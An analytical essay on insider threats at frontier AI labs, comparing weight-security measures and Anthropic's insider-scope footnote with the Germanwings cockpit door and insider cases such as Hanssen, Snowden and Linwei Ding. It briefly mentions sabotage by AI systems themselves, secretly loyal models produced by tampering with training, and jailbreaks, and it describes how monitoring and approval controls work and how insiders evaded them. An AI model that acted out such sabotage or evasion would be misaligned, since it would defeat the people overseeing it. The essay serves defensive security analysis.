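# Security measures against outsiders that strengthen insiders at frontier AI labs

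## What labs protect, and whom they count as an insider

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their most closely guarded asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and both criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to try. Labs respond by limiting how many people can access the weights, isolating the computers that hold them and recording activity on those computers. Most of these measures are designed to stop thieves from outside the lab. They also determine which few insiders keep their access and who can notice what those insiders do with it, sometimes without anyone intending it. The question is when measures against outsiders weaken the checks on insiders.

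### The weights, the training pipeline and three abuses

The case for guarding weights ahead of everything else rests largely on cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

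Weights are also easier to guard than most of the other information labs protect. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time, and few jobs require reading the whole file. A model's architecture is harder to guard because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough to memorize. Although weights are easier to guard, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

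The training pipeline is everything that produces the weights: data, code, machines and procedures. RAND's 2024 report largely sets it aside. The report covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and treats the integrity of a model (whether anybody has altered it) as important but out of scope. Anthropic also leaned toward protecting weights for a while. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, worries in his personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this focus drew effort away from duller improvements that would have made the company safer overall.

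The three abuses at issue require different kinds of access. Copying the weights is the one most security plans address. A copy can run anywhere, outside the lab's monitoring, and the lab cannot recall it.

Labs have good reasons to keep a guardrail-free model, which lacks the refusals and filters of the public product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, required evaluators to test models without their safety mechanisms, because those mechanisms can hide a dangerous ability. Somebody inside the lab can therefore get help from such a model that no customer would get, without copying the model or moving anything off the lab's computers.

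Tampering with training means changing the data, code or weights so that the model behaves as the tamperer wants. The result could be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The lab itself then delivers the altered model to its users.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and described the security that would probably thwart each class. Labs and the people who assess them now commonly use the resulting Security Levels to measure security.

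| Security Level | Attacker that the defences should probably thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities and spend little effort on any one target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking services in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in operations to which they give top priority |

The classes mark points on a continuum and come mainly from expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Insiders are hard to place on this scale because they are dangerous for the access they start with, which lets them do a lot with a modest budget. A state intelligence service may also recruit or coerce an employee, who then is both the insider in SL3 and the spy in SL4.

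Labs are still far from reaching the upper security levels. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability in February 2026 that, within two years, the company's models would have abilities that call for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or nearly pausing it.

### The main defences

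In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include a deployment standard against misuse of the product and a security standard against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main security measures from among more than 100 new controls.

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that it would replace standing, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, limited to the permissions each task needs. Researchers would get tools that let them work with a model without touching the weights directly. The same plan included compartmentation, which limits each person's knowledge and access to what their work needs. Staff would have clearance levels, and each role would have separate permissions, covering training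 techniques as well as weights. A second person has to approve each request for access to the weights themselves.

Labs also isolate the computers that hold weights. Dividing a network into segments stops an intruder in one part from moving into another. A stricter version puts the weights on their own single-purpose network, and Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on machines with no outside connection.

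Egress limits cap how fast data can leave the secure area, which makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. If a model fills two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte per second, a thief who has beaten every other control still needs about 23 days to get the file out, and the unusual flow of data may expose the theft long before then. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic does not publish its own. Anthropic called the first version of its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time.

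Approved-software lists restrict employees' laptops to programs the company has cleared, which blocks much ordinary malware. In repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviewers on some code changes, names a team as owner of each critical part, and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically so that each one can be traced to a person.

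Security events are logged in a central store, and software searches them for anomalies. Decoys, including fake model weights, are placed to detect people looking where they shouldn't. Anthropic had 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range its policy had anticipated. The first item on its list of unfinished work was reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

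### Basic and sophisticated insiders

In the broad sense, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, including employees, contractors, partners and executives. An outsider is anyone without that access, from a lone criminal to an intelligence service. Outsiders often use an insider's access, for example by stealing a password.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, alongside criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. But the standard covered only basic insider risk, which a footnote defined as risk from an insider with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It did not cover sophisticated insider risk, which comes from an insider who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

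Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" depends entirely on access, not skill. The term covers a careless engineer who may request an hour on the right server, but not a highly skilled intruder on the sales staff, who counts as basic. Employees who can request access to weights are therefore sophisticated insiders, so the approval rule on weights checks people whom the standard does not claim to stop. Anthropic's main explanation for the rule was that it gives protection when someone compromises a single user's account.

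The footnote took this form on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision. Critics disagreed, pointing out that nobody outside the company could tell what fraction of employees fell into the excluded group, since the policy did not explain what counts as a system that processes weights. One critic added that criminal gangs typically get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access, so a lab that cannot defend against its own engineers may also struggle to defend against the gangs.

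Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes. ASL-3 applies to two kinds of capability, and Anthropic gave a separate reason for each. The first is the ability to give people with a basic technical education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger arises when large numbers of users get access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The relatively few employees who might manage a theft add little to the total. The second is the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Here the concern is sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally doesn't involve stolen weights.

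The first argument is reasonable, but it depends on the number of capable employees staying small and on a thief not passing the weights to many others. The second leaves out people. If the danger is sabotage from within, an employee who tampers with training is as relevant as a misbehaving model, but the changelog does not discuss such employees. The deployment standard, under which Anthropic had required access controls and monitoring since October 2024, covered staff use of less guarded models.

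Even inside Anthropic, the aim of ASL-3 security was unclear. According to Karnofsky, some people believed it should stop technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing weights, while others believed the goal was lower. He considers the higher goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower one even without measures such as egress limits.

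### The dispute over cloud providers

The footnote also did not specify whose employees it meant. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are stored there too. On the day in late 2025 when Anthropic announced its hosting partnership with Microsoft, Oliver Habryka, head of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

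Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and it is extremely hard to protect a computer from someone who can open it up. Habryka did not think the policy's insider exclusion covered this case, because the policy refers to "internal employees" and deals with partners' environments under a separate heading. On this reading, "insider" has to mean Anthropic's own people, or at most its contractors. Otherwise a competitor's chief executive would count as a sophisticated insider merely because the competitor hosts the model. Habryka objected that a written commitment ought to mean what readers take it to mean, but did not call Anthropic's choice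 reckless. Nor did Habryka think such a theft likely, putting the chance that any of the three hosts would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at around 6 per cent.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where the company deploys its models, and that it had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Anthropic had asked its hosts for equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval of access for model deployments. Karnofsky instead argued that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, and cited a page where the American government's cybersecurity agency defines insider threats. The category makes sense because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work,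 and because a company has its own motives to vet them and keep their number small. The concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, and theft by a cloud company's executives added little to it.

Habryka, who had discussed the question with roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, called Karnofsky's reading of "insider" idiosyncratic. They never agreed on whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments, and they also differed over which kind of access the footnote meant. Karnofsky had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, and could not find out why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process" them. In a data centre, these are very different groups of people. Habryka saw that the narrower reading made Anthropic's commitment harder to meet. A technician or manager who can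 reach the machine but isn't authorised to access the weights would not count as a sophisticated insider, so the standard would require protection against that person. Karnofsky guessed, without confidence, that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data, and an outside audit that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had published a paper on protections that data centres would need and mostly lacked.

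Habryka's reading fits the text of the policy better, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". An official definition supports Karnofsky's broader sense. Neither point shows how many people could actually get the weights out. Habryka put the group at 2,000 to 3,000 under the broad definition, while readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Nobody published a count, although the number matters more for designing controls than who is called an insider.

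### What replaced the standard in 2026

Karnofsky had promised to press for clearer wording. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026 and stopped listing controls for future capability levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment but moved RAND's SL4 into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

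The version of 8 July 2026 drops the formal division into basic and sophisticated insiders, along with the list of attackers in and out of scope. A developer should now make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, the argument cover insiders with the highest levels of access, under controls that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic's own, more modest plan for that stage is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term that now includes the AI systems themselves. The policy still does not specify whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. The protections that Anthropic does commit to maintain are the ones it built while sophisticated insiders were out of scope.

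The July version also limited access to Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to read them. Now Anthropic must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information material to the assessment is sensitive enough that access must be more tightly restricted, especially as the workforce grows. The change makes a leak less likely, but it also prevents most employees from checking the full reasoning behind a decision to go ahead.

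## The reinforced cockpit door and the Germanwings crash

Reinforced cockpit doors are a security measure against outsiders that strengthened an insider. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could break down from the cabin. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used one of these doors to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators reconstructed the flight almost to the second, and European regulators have since changed their position on the remedy twice.

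### Why regulators wanted stronger doors

BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators, traces the reinforced door to the weeks after the 2001 attacks. The American Secretary of Transportation formed a Rapid Response Team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, which agreed that cockpit doors needed strengthening at once. The team also considered whether stronger doors might cause accidents, and judged that risk small compared with the risk of another intrusion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed, and international rules followed. Large passenger aircraft must now have a cockpit door that resists small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their seat.

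Regulators knew that pilots might pass out, so European rules required that crew be able to open the cockpit door from outside in an emergency, according to WiredGov's *Factsheet on EU security measures in civil airliners*. The same rules let a pilot leave for the toilet without anyone taking the empty place. The BEA found that the authorities had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, such as a pilot who wanted to crash, either when they wrote the rules or when they later refined them.

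### How the lock worked

Each airline could adjust the lock's settings. On the Germanwings Airbus A320, a crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code on a keypad in the cabin. A buzzer sounded in the cockpit for one second, and the pilots could check the area outside the door on camera. They controlled the lock with a three-position switch. Holding it at UNLOCK released the door. Moving it to LOCK kept the door locked and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and each further use of LOCK started another five minutes. If the pilots did nothing, the door stayed locked.

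A separate emergency code was meant for cases where the pilots could not respond. Entering it sounded a buzzer for 15 seconds. If nobody in the cockpit touched the switch during that time, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could cancel the request by moving the switch to LOCK within the 15 seconds.

The delay distinguishes an unconscious pilot from a conscious one, but not a pilot refusing entry to a hijacker from one refusing entry to the captain, because both move the same switch in the same direction. The designers chose to let whoever was inside keep the door locked in both cases.

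### The flight on 24 March 2015

The co-pilot seems to have rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the co-pilot repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. The aircraft was already descending on instructions from air traffic control, so the settings did not change its path. French radars could receive the selected altitude from aircraft, but controllers' screens did not yet display it.

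On the return flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain again left the co-pilot alone. The times below are in UTC, one hour behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain opens the door to leave, and it closes three seconds later |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot changes the target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the descent begins |
| 9:33:47 | A controller asks what altitude the flight has clearance for and gets no answer |
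| 9:34:31 | The buzzer sounds for one second |
| 9:35:04 | The first of four interphone calls comes from the cabin |
| 9:35:32 | The first of six knocks on the door |
| 9:37:13 | A muffled voice asks the co-pilot to open the door |
| 9:39:30 | The first of five violent blows on the door |
| 9:40:41 | The ground-proximity warning starts |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The captain and cabin crew had less than 11 minutes to act, and for the first four they had no obvious reason to worry. The microphones recorded the co-pilot breathing until seconds before the impact.

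It is uncertain whether anyone typed the emergency code. The recording from the crash contains a single buzz, most probably from a routine request to enter, but not the 15-second buzz that the code triggers. Either nobody typed the code or the co-pilot had already used the lock switch to disable the keypad. Investigators flew a similar A320 to record the sounds of its controls, but could not identify the switch on the crash recording. This uncertainty makes little difference to the lesson, since a conscious pilot could have refused the emergency code.

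Vetting had failed before the cockpit door mattered. The co-pilot had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. No doctor told the airline or the authorities, and the co-pilot did not pass on all his sick notes. Pilots were supposed to report their own loss of fitness, but he was ill, and reporting it would have ended his career.

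The BEA also questioned how medical standards treat mental illness. The usual standard, the "1% rule", tolerates some risk that a pilot becomes incapacitated because a second pilot can take over. That reasoning fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit, or if the first is crashing the aircraft on purpose. The BEA therefore suggested a target at least 100 times stricter (0.01 per cent) for the risk of failing to detect dangerous mental disorders. It had no evidence that closer psychiatric checks could reach that target. Most specialists it consulted thought extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots would be unproductive, partly because a patient can hide an illness.

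### LAM Mozambique flight 470

A very similar crash had happened 16 months earlier. On 29 November 2013, the first officer of LAM Mozambique flight 470 left the cockpit to use the toilet. The captain, now alone, lowered the autopilot's target altitude in three steps from 38,000 feet to 592 feet, well below the elevation of the ground ahead. The Embraer 190 crashed in a Namibian national park a little over six minutes after the descent began, killing all 33 people on board. The cockpit recorders captured repeated banging on the door.

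Unlike Germanwings, LAM already required two people on the flight deck at all times. The accident summary *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013* reports that this rule was in the airline's flight manual and that Namibian investigators listed the crew's failure to follow it as a contributing factor. The investigators asked Mozambique's regulator to find a way to make sure crews complied. They also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, to study threats from both sides of the cockpit door.

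The procedure might have saved the flight if the crew had followed it, but nothing on the aircraft enforced it. A pilot could leave the cockpit and the door would close behind him whether or not anyone had taken his place.

### The two-person rule, its relaxation and its return

Euronews (2015) reported that before the crash Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, did not require a flight attendant to enter the cockpit when a pilot left, although other airlines did. Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), a bulletin advising airlines to reassess the risk of leaving a pilot alone. It recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or taking equivalent measures.

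The BEA saw two benefits in keeping a second person in the cockpit. A flight attendant there could open the door, and their presence might interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking common in people who are about to kill themselves. An EASA task force reported in July 2015 that airlines in many countries had long used this procedure without reported problems, and recommended keeping it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the rule had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks, and that the crash was an extremely rare event. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that airlines could drop the rule. There was also a security argument against it, because each time a pilot takes a break, the rule lets another person into the cockpit that the door is supposed to protect.

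In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice, asking each airline to assess the risk of leaving a pilot alone and decide whether to require a second person. The factors to consider, as reproduced in OPSGROUP's *Minimum cockpit occupancy new rules in Europe*, include how the airline screens its pilots, how stable their employment is and whether they have psychological support. This made the second person optional where an airline trusted its vetting, although vetting had failed at Germanwings.

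EASA reversed its position again on 18 May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored two authorised people in the cockpit as the preferred arrangement. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and a national authority may accept an airline's alternative if a documented risk assessment shows equivalent safety. It also does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew or cockpits without a spare seat.

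The bulletin describes the second person's duties more specifically than its predecessors did. That person operates the door until the absent pilot returns, raises the alarm if something goes wrong and stays out of the pilots' seats. A flight attendant needs more than 12 months' experience with the airline to fill this role, and senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin to handle emergencies there.

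EASA's main stated aim this time is to deal with a lone pilot who becomes incapacitated, and it cites incidents at Transavia in 2012 and Lufthansa in 2024 as well as the two crashes. The case for a second person is strong in that situation, since they only have to notice the problem and open the door, but it is weaker against a pilot who intends to crash. EASA says experience in countries with mandatory policies shows they are effective, but the experience it describes mainly shows that the extra person has not created a greater danger. Deliberate crashes are so rare that many years without one would be little evidence of how many the rule had prevented.

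### The American rule and the second barrier

EASA lists the United States, China and Japan among the places where a two-person policy is mandatory. American regulators have also added another barrier against people in the cabin. An intruder has a brief opportunity when the cockpit door opens in flight, and crews have traditionally blocked the way with a trolley, according to Runway Girl Network's *US airlines get more time to install secondary cockpit barriers*.

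A 2023 FAA rule requires a second physical barrier, which the crew must close and lock whenever the cockpit door is open in flight. The barrier must hold an intruder back for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to shut the cockpit door. After a one-year delay, the requirement took effect for newly built passenger airliners on 25 August 2026. The aviation magazine Airways reports that airlines do not have to retrofit older aircraft, although the main American pilots' union wants them to.

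The second barrier does not protect against a pilot who is alone in the cockpit. The BEA examined a similar panel that one airline used to close off the area around the cockpit door and the toilet, and concluded that it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash. The American system relies on the two-person policy to protect against such a pilot.

### Three conditions, and the trouble with an override

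The Germanwings crash was possible because the co-pilot was alone in the cockpit, the door lock gave priority to the person inside, and nobody outside could overrule him. Changing any one of these conditions might have saved the flight, but each change has limits.

A second person in the cockpit cannot always prevent a crash, and neither can a pilot who gets back in. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately dived into the ground with the co-pilot in the cockpit, killing 44 people. In 1999, before airlines reinforced cockpit doors, an EgyptAir captain returned to find the aircraft diving and tried to pull it up while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. All 217 people on board died.

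A lock that gives priority to the person inside can also save an aircraft. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York began talking incoherently and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the original captain came back and tried to use his entry code, the first officer called on passengers to restrain him, and the aircraft landed safely. A lock that the captain could open against the first officer's wishes might have let him back in and endangered the flight.

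The same difficulty affects every override. A key, code or fingerprint that opens the door against the wishes of the pilot inside will also work for a hijacker who steals it or threatens its owner. Under the existing design, a hijacker who forces a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code still has to wait 15 seconds, during which the pilots can keep the door locked. If pilots had lacked that power, the Germanwings captain could have got back in, but hijackers would also have had more reason to target flight attendants for the code.

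The BEA considered giving pilots fingerprint access and having them take a key when they leave the cockpit. It also considered moving the reinforced door behind the toilet, so that a pilot on a break would remain inside the protected area. Moving the door would avoid creating a key that a hijacker could take, but passengers would lose a toilet. The BEA concluded that the options either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. It recommended no change to the doors, because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

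### Fewer losses in total, and a new danger

The BEA gave no numbers for that comparison, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. "Losses" means the expected number of aircraft lost over a fixed, very large number of flights.

| Invented example | Losses to outsiders | Losses to insiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old door | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Reinforced door | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reinforced door and a second person | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

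The reinforced door prevents nine losses to outsiders and causes two more to insiders, so the total falls by seven and airlines should fit it. But some passengers die who would have lived with the old door, and insiders now cause three-quarters of the remaining losses, up from one in eleven. Designers should therefore look for the next improvement in protection against insiders. In the last row, a second person in the cockpit halves the insider losses but slightly raises the outsider losses, because more people pass through the door.

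A measure like this reduces total losses only if it prevents more outsider losses than the insider losses it adds. That depends heavily on how bad the outside threat was to begin with. If outsiders had caused only two losses with the old door, and the new door cut that to one while still raising insider losses from one to three, total losses would rise from three to four.

The hardest figure to estimate is how many losses outsiders would have caused with the old door, because nobody can count the hijackings that the new door prevented. The insider losses that the new door makes possible are visible and get investigated. Someone could therefore easily undervalue the door by looking only at the accident record, or miss the insider losses by looking only at hijackings.

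### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Reinforced cockpit doors and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard are most alike in the threats they left out. The people who reinforced the doors concentrated on threats from the cabin and largely trusted whoever was in the cockpit. The ASL-3 standard likewise left out sophisticated insiders. Both measures left the most trusted people with the fewest obstacles. However, the large differences between a cockpit and a lab affect which remedies make sense.

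The co-pilot needed sole control of the aircraft for ten minutes. Someone copying model weights doesn't need to shut anyone out, and colleagues may keep working normally during the theft. An override that could have saved the Germanwings flight is of little use once a theft is complete, because cutting off the thief's access doesn't bring the copy back. It would be more useful against someone running a guardrail-free model on the lab's own computers, because colleagues could stop the misuse while it was happening. A lab can also have far more time to respond than the captain had, since a low enough egress limit makes a theft take weeks.

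Tampering with training can also go unnoticed for much longer than a crash. An airline knows within hours that it has lost an aircraft, and investigators usually recover recordings. A secret loyalty could sit in a model for months before anybody notices it, if anybody does. The delay gives reviewers a chance to find and undo the change before release, which a flight crew doesn't have. But it also makes the insider column of the table very hard to fill in. The BEA searched accident databases going back to 1980 and found 12 events in which a crew member's deliberate act or mental disorder was a known or possible factor, whereas a lab with no recorded sabotage may have missed it.

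A flight attendant can see whether a pilot is alone in the cockpit, but many people at a lab may have access at the same time, each from a separate keyboard. Having colleagues in the office is no safeguard if an engineer can run a command without anyone else's agreement. The lab equivalent of the two-person rule is therefore a system that blocks the command until a second person approves it, though that person may still approve it without really examining the request.

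Recording what insiders do may prevent more harm at a lab than it could in a cockpit. The threat of being caught could not deter a co-pilot who intended to die, but an employee who wants money, influence or a career afterwards has reason to fear a log that somebody else reads.

An aircraft in flight needs somebody at the controls at all times, so a pilot left alone must still be able to act. Most work on model weights can wait an hour. If the second approver is away, a lab can keep the weights locked until that person returns, with a narrow exception for real emergencies.

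## Insider cases and the checks that were missing

The Germanwings co-pilot used a defence against hijackers to keep his captain out of the cockpit. Insiders in other fields have also done great damage, sometimes helped by such defences and sometimes not. The five cases below involve a prime minister's bodyguards, an FBI spy hunter, a biodefence scientist, an intelligence contractor and a Google engineer. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan (2014), uses the first three cases, among many others, to draw ten lessons for people who guard nuclear sites.

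### Indira Gandhi's bodyguards

In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats against her and her family followed, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence. The officer in charge of her personal security later admitted that the new arrangements were meant to stop an attack from outside and that his team had not foreseen one from inside the house.

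Other officials had seen the risk and suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed one community from her own home. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. Beant Singh had guarded her for years and was her favourite, while Satwant Singh was new to the team.

Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule their security staff for purely personal or political reasons. But the staff's proposal was crude. It would have moved loyal guards away along with dangerous ones and left every non-Sikh guard as unchecked as before. Gandhi had no check that applied to every armed person close to her. Such a check is hard to design, because a bodyguard who is unarmed or far away is not much use. A second guard can watch the first, but in this case both were in the plot. Choosing pairs at random just before each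 shift would have made it harder for two conspirators to be on duty together.

Guards are often involved in other insider cases. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, they committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. Serving members of Pakistan's armed forces took part in at least two attempts to kill Pervez Musharraf while he was president. In 2011 the Afghan president's brother was killed by his principal guard, who had worked with the family for seven years.

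### Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. The FBI called the case possibly the worst intelligence disaster in American history. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, the part of the Bureau that looks for foreign spies, so he could follow its investigations and change how he contacted the Russians whenever he felt close to being caught. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether he was under suspicion. He knew which job changes within the Bureau required a lie-detector test and avoided them.

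The lie-detector tests may not have mattered much, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, passed his. The database searches were a better chance to catch Hanssen. It is suspicious for a counterintelligence officer to look up his own name repeatedly, but somebody independent has to read the search records to catch it. If the records go only to the counterintelligence unit, the suspect or his friends may be reading them. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong monitoring of the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders.

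The same weakness affects the fake model weights that AI labs use as decoys, which are useless against the security engineer who planted them.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

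The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI suggested. Investigators had used genetic mutations to link the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed this work in 2011 and concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people also had access to the flask. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, such as the long hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out.

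Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion as the best reading of the evidence. They think Ivins mainly wanted to revive national interest in anthrax and did not intend to kill many people, because a scientist with his skills could have killed far more. This account of his motives assumes he was guilty, so it is at least as uncertain as his guilt.

If the FBI was right, the missing check was a second person in the laboratory. Counting the stock would not have helped much, because a thief can take a trace of spores, grow more elsewhere and leave the flask looking full. Model weights are similar, since copying them leaves the original in place.

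The response to the letters also gave more people the kind of access that the FBI believed had made the attacks possible. Government spending on biodefence rose steeply, and so did the number of laboratories and people approved to handle dangerous pathogens. Each of those people had to pass a federal background check, but that is a weak safeguard against somebody like Ivins, a long-serving scientist whom his employer already trusted.

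### Snowden and the NSA's two-person rule

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General, who later audited the agency's response.

Snowden had been a system administrator, a job that comes with more access than ordinary users need. The NSA could not abolish this privileged access, because somebody has to repair servers, move data and set other people's permissions. But it could have required a second person's approval before an administrator did anything sensitive. In June 2013, after the first leaks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced such a two-person rule for system administrators.

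The rule became part of a programme of 40 measures called Secure the Net. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then visited four sites to examine seven measures on privileged access, and reported in August 2016 that only two of the seven were fully effective.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration, with tiers of access | Effective |
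| Count of administrators, removing privileges that people did not need | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Second authentication stage for administrators | Partly in place, and missing for some high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

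The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, so anyone who got into the room could reach the machines. The agency also lacked guidance on managing the keys. The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of a strategy for carrying out the measures and judging whether they were complete.

It is hard to tell what the audit concluded about the two-person rule, partly because the public version is heavily redacted. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press summary, credits the NSA with cutting its number of administrators, but the auditors found that it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users overall. Both findings can be true because an agency can take privileges away from some people while letting others keep or gain them.

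The two-person rule that the auditors examined also covered only entry to server rooms. An administrator can copy files from a desk without entering one. Preventing that depends on authentication, monitoring and limits on removable media, which the NSA had not finished putting in place. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that, more than three years after the leaks began, the agency had still not done enough to reduce the risk of another leak.

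### Linwei Ding's 19 months

The case closest to an AI lab's business is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its AI supercomputers. The files he took, which included no model weights, described how Google builds and runs the machines that train its models, including the design of its custom chips, the systems that connect thousands of chips, and the software that assigns work to them. The files belong to the training pipeline, and Ding's job gave him permission to read them.

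According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The government counted 1,255 documents and around 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

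An egress limit would hardly have slowed him. A cap of one megabyte per second could delay the theft of model weights for weeks, but he could still have sent out all 14,000 pages in about 23 minutes, assuming 100 kilobytes per page.

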